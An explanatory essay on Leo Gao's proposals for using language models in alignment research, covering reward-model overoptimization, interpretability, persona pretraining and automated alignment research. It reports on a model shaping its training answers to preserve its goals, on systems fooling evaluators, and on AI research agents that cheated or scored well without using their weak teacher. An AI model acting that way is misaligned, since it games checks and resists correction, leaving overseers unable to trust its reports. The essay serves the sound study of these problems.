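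The model had therefore chosen an ending for the line and written towards it. A mesa-optimizer would need this ability, but here the model used it only to finish a couplet that the prompt had asked for. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further as an assistant, so the experiment cannot show that text prediction alone produced the ability. Text prediction easily could have, because poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, and anyone predicting the line has to guess that rhyme. A model can learn to look ahead even when each of its predictions is scored separately.

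Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide better evidence about pure predictors. They recorded the internal activity of several models playing many characters, and found that it varied most with how closely the character resembled the usual helpful assistant. When they pushed a model's activity away from the assistant, the model became more likely to identify as something else. Models also drifted away from the assistant without being pushed, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own nature. The same direction in the activity existed in models trained only to predict text, where it was associated with helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

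This fits janus's account well. Later training seems to have built the assistant largely from characters that the model could already simulate. The experiments do not show whether the network has any goals apart from those of its characters. In practice, the distinction between the network's goals and its characters' goals matters less for an assistant than for GPT-3, whose characters changed with every prompt. If one character appears in nearly every conversation and can act on a user's behalf, its goals matter whether or not the network has any of its own.

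Neither experiment tests for deceptive alignment, and the reasons for thinking it unlikely in a pure predictor are weaker for a model that has been through reinforcement learning. A pure predictor takes no actions during training, so janus expects it to have no interest in consequences. That reasoning doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model acts and the score it receives changes what it will do later. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that a model's knowledge of its own situation may become more useful to it during reinforcement learning.

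If such a model worked out during training how its answers would shape later versions of itself, and chose them to protect its current goals, it might still be imitating a character, since people have written about AI systems that would do this. The behaviour could still be harmful, because if the character's reasoning decides how the model acts in training, it can preserve the character's goals as effectively as if they were the model's own.

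## How did Gao propose to use such a model for alignment, and how have the proposals fared?

Gao wanted to build a weakly aligned system, which people could trust enough to get useful help from, and use it to work on strong alignment. A strongly aligned system would stay safe even when it optimized very hard for its goal. People are only weakly aligned by this standard. Gao thought that pushing human motives to their limit would produce results very far from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

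All four of his proposals aimed only at weak alignment. The one he considered possibly the most interesting, and risky, was to extract a reward model, which scores how good outcomes are, from what the language model has learned about people.

### Alignment by Default

The idea of extraction came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he considers whether AI might turn out aligned if developers just carried on with deep learning. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they did, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could pick them out from the molecules. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to build a system that acts on human values, because someone also has to find those values in a form the system can use.

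Wentworth drew some hope from the fact that networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees. He thought this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the properties of an object that have effects far away from it. The position of one molecule in a leaf has no detectable effect across a field, because the random motion of the air drowns it out. A network cannot keep track of every molecule, so it learns the summary. Wentworth thought "human" was a similar summary, which would include people's values much as the summary of a tree includes how it branches. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values.

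He then suggested how that representation might make up for bad training data. Data about human values is always a proxy for those values. If raters reward answers that look right, a system can score well by learning to make answers look right. But if the ratings are noisy and the system can draw on a network that already represents human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to predict the ratings, and the noise may hide the small extra gain from modelling the raters' mistakes. The data would have to be good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal the raters' errors. Wentworth admitted that there might be no data that meets both conditions, and gave this step a 10–20% chance. Multiplying that by the 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would keep whichever systems seemed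 to work, thereby selecting for systems that only looked aligned.

Gao suggested three ways to use what a language model has learned about human values. Developers could train the model further on a proxy, such as the ETHICS dataset of moral judgements, and hope that it came to rely on its own representation of human values. Interpretability tools might find the part of the network that represents CEV. A learned prompt, made of numbers that are adjusted in training while the model stays unchanged, might also select that part. Gao hoped to aim at anything people could describe in language, even if nobody could define it formally, whereas methods that infer values from behaviour can learn only what people's choices reveal.

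Gao also thought developers could improve the odds. Wentworth had to hope that human values were a natural abstraction, but by the resolution argument, how easily a model learns a concept depends on its training data. Developers could change that data to make human values easier to learn. Still, Gao put the chance of the whole approach working at about 10%, because many things had to go right.

### Optimizing against a reward model

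Charlie Steiner's worry about using a language model inside an optimization process applies to the extracted values too. He hoped other ways of learning values would solve this problem and make alignment by default unnecessary. Gao also saw no guarantee that the extracted model would withstand optimization, but he expected it to do much better than rules written by hand. He thought developers would probably use it as one component of a larger reward system.

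The following year Gao, by then at OpenAI, helped to measure the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the answer with the highest proxy score from n samples.

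As they optimized harder, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement in the gold score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. As an invented example, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and is then 1 point above where it started. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain has gone. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

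Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. Random noise in a proxy would only slow the rise in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped improving the answers.

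The proxies were language models further trained on preferences, which is close to one of the routes Gao suggested in 2021. If that training had given them a robust concept of a good answer, the gold score should not have fallen so readily. But the gold model was also imperfect, and a proxy that had somehow learned real human values would have lost points wherever those values differed from the gold model's scoring. The experiment supports Steiner's worry about reward models in general, but it does not rule out extracting a good one.

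Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that more data helps only slowly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score their proxies could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by only 41%. They also derived that the KL divergence at which optimization should stop grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

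### Gao's change of mind

In March 2023 Gao gave up much of his hope for extraction. He wrote in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* that he had once expected language models to learn human values from human data, so that researchers would only have to point to those values. He now thought that the values a model learns this way are the wrong target.

His example was also a tree. Suppose a model has to predict whether someone will call each object they see a tree. It will learn the test that the person applies, including the test's mistakes, because a convincing fake will fool the person and the model has to predict that too. The person is trying to identify real trees, which we might define as whatever they would call a tree after studying biology for as long as it took. But they might never settle on an answer, or might settle on a wrong one, and the test they use now is a better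 guide to what they will say today than what they would say after all that study. Training a model to predict human text therefore favors learning the fallible test over learning what a real tree is.

The same applies to values. A powerful system that maximized whatever passed our test for a good outcome would look for ways to fool us. Gao's example was a universe filled with pictures of smiling people. Telling the system in plain English to pursue what is really good would not help, because the model would still have to work out what those words refer to. Gao compared this to asking a person in a room with a molecule-by-molecule simulation about the real tree. The person may understand the question perfectly and still be unable to find the tree among the molecules.

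This is Wentworth's original problem again. Much of Gao's remaining optimism depended on something like Wentworth's answer, that some concepts may be useful to any intelligence, but Gao expected a model's concepts to differ more from ours as it became more capable.

One reader suggested that live human feedback would force a model to connect our words to real things. If people rewarded it for cutting down a tree, it would have to learn what a tree was. Gao replied that the model could replace the tree with a papier-mâché one and fool the person giving the feedback. His 2022 experiment could not have detected this kind of failure, because it treated the gold model's labels as the truth. The paper on that experiment mentions the problem, with the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

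Another reader asked whether the fallible test might be enough if the aim was an honest AI that accepted correction and helped build its successor, and if nobody optimized too hard. Gao found this plausible. He said he had been thinking about "really superhuman systems" and was arguing against the claim that having human concepts somewhere inside such a system would be enough for things to go well. The more modest part of his 2021 plan, which aimed only for weak alignment, might therefore still work. His argument is a much stronger objection to extracting CEV, because CEV is about what people would want after reflection, and most human text records what they think now.

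### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers have made more progress extracting simple concepts from models than extracting values. Gao worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Gao's OpenAI colleagues Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They compared its good and bad answers to the same prompts and looked for the features that contributed most to the difference. One feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, increased misalignment by 53% when they activated it in a separate, well-behaved model.

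Researchers can find an internal feature that matters for alignment and use it to change a model's behaviour, but a feature for inflammatory language is much simpler than a representation of human values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also relied on another model, GPT-5, to judge which answers were misaligned, so any mistakes it made would carry over into their method.

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues presented weight-sparse transformers, which they trained to be easier to understand from the start. They forced most of the weights connecting neurons to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand, and trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

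One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close a quotation. A neuron detects the opening mark, another records which kind it was, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and found that the model did make mistakes on long lists. Their explanation had predicted a failure they had not yet seen, which is strong evidence that they understood the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

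Each circuit took about a day to interpret, and the method became difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. Sparse models are also so inefficient that Gao and colleagues did not expect them ever to match the best ordinary ones. They had early results with "bridges" that translate between the activity of a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that people could study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero connections make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

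In a December 2025 post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defended the goal of understanding networks completely. He argued that people who know why an alignment method works can better predict when it will fail. He also admitted that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and that full understanding might be impossible. A critic replied that AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could keep it all in mind.

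Extracting values would not require understanding the whole network, since researchers would only need to find one part of it. But they would have to recognise that part, and Wentworth had pointed out that nobody knows what form a representation of human values would take. A circuit for quotation marks is much easier to recognise, because everyone agrees on the right answer.

### Changing the training data

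Gao's suggestion that developers could use data to make a concept easier to learn has had more encouraging results. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections to about 10% of the documents in a training set. A separate model wrote the reflections, which comment on each document in the first person in light of a written constitution and make up about 0.55% of the text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of this mixture, then trained it to act as an assistant in the same reflective style.

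On moral dilemmas unlike those in its training, this model chose the misaligned option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without the reflections, and about 19 points less often than one given them only near the end of its main training. In smaller models trained on less text, these advantages were only about 2 and 4 points. The values came at least partly from the early training. When Minder and colleagues removed every mention of an article of the constitution from the assistant training, the model still cited that article 21% as often as before, on average.

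However, the benefits appeared on the dilemmas only when the assistant training matched the reflections, and further training on chemistry weakened them. Minder and colleagues have not tested whether the benefits last through reinforcement learning. They measured the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, because models often hedged or refused when they could answer freely. The results support Gao's idea that early data can shape what a model does with its knowledge of values, but the method produces a character rather than a reward model. It also still has the tree problem, since the reflections contain another model's reading of a constitution, including any mistakes.

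### Emulation, questions and amplification

Gao suggested emulating an Einstein with the combined knowledge of humanity who could think a thousand times faster. His main worry was that people have biases and might tamper with their own sense of reward, so even a perfect copy would be only weakly aligned. Language models have become good at imitating ordinary conversation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared models trained only on text prediction with versions trained further as assistants. On a scale where 1 means that samples of human and model text are indistinguishable, the text-only models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the assistant versions did substantially worse. Matching the variety of people's messages is much easier than reproducing how a great physicist thinks.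 Kang and colleagues also found it hard to make a model behave as if it did not know something. That difficulty would not prevent Gao's plan from working, since he wanted an Einstein who knew more than the original, but the emulation would be less like any person whose character we know.

An oracle would only answer questions, and a version called STEM AI would be limited to science. Gao thought this was the most likely option by default, because GPT-3 already answered questions with little prompting. Most of the objections he had read seemed to apply only to strong alignment, though he was not very confident that an oracle would be safe enough for weak alignment. He suggested training on scientific text alone to see how this changed a model's understanding. A related test by Minder and colleagues suggests that leaving out bad material may not be enough to give a model better values. One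 of their models was kept from learning from harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the text, and it showed none of the improvement on moral dilemmas that the reflections had produced. Removing harmful documents is much less drastic than removing everything except science. But by Gao's argument about text, scientific papers also contain information about the people who wrote them, so a STEM AI might still learn a good deal about people.

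Gao was cautiously optimistic about human amplification, which he considered the most established approach. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts, gives them to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. Gao suggested that language models could imitate the human in the first method or the debaters in the second. He cautioned that both methods depend on how well aligned people are, and that some hard problems may not divide into manageable parts.

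These methods are meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested a version of that problem in which a weak model trains a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of adjusting known methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working together, reached 0.97 in five more days at a cost of about $18,000. The main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, which is also what a reward model does. But according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues' technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the best method scored only 0.47 on a coding task, and another of the copies' top methods made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the copies also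 found ways to score well without using the weak teacher.

The experiment comes close to Gao's larger plan, in which a weakly aligned system does alignment research. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In related experiments, about 2.4% of the research agents' transcripts contained attempts to cheat. Anthropic (2026) considers such work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, whereas human judges could miss an AI researcher's errors, but nobody has such a benchmark for strong alignment.
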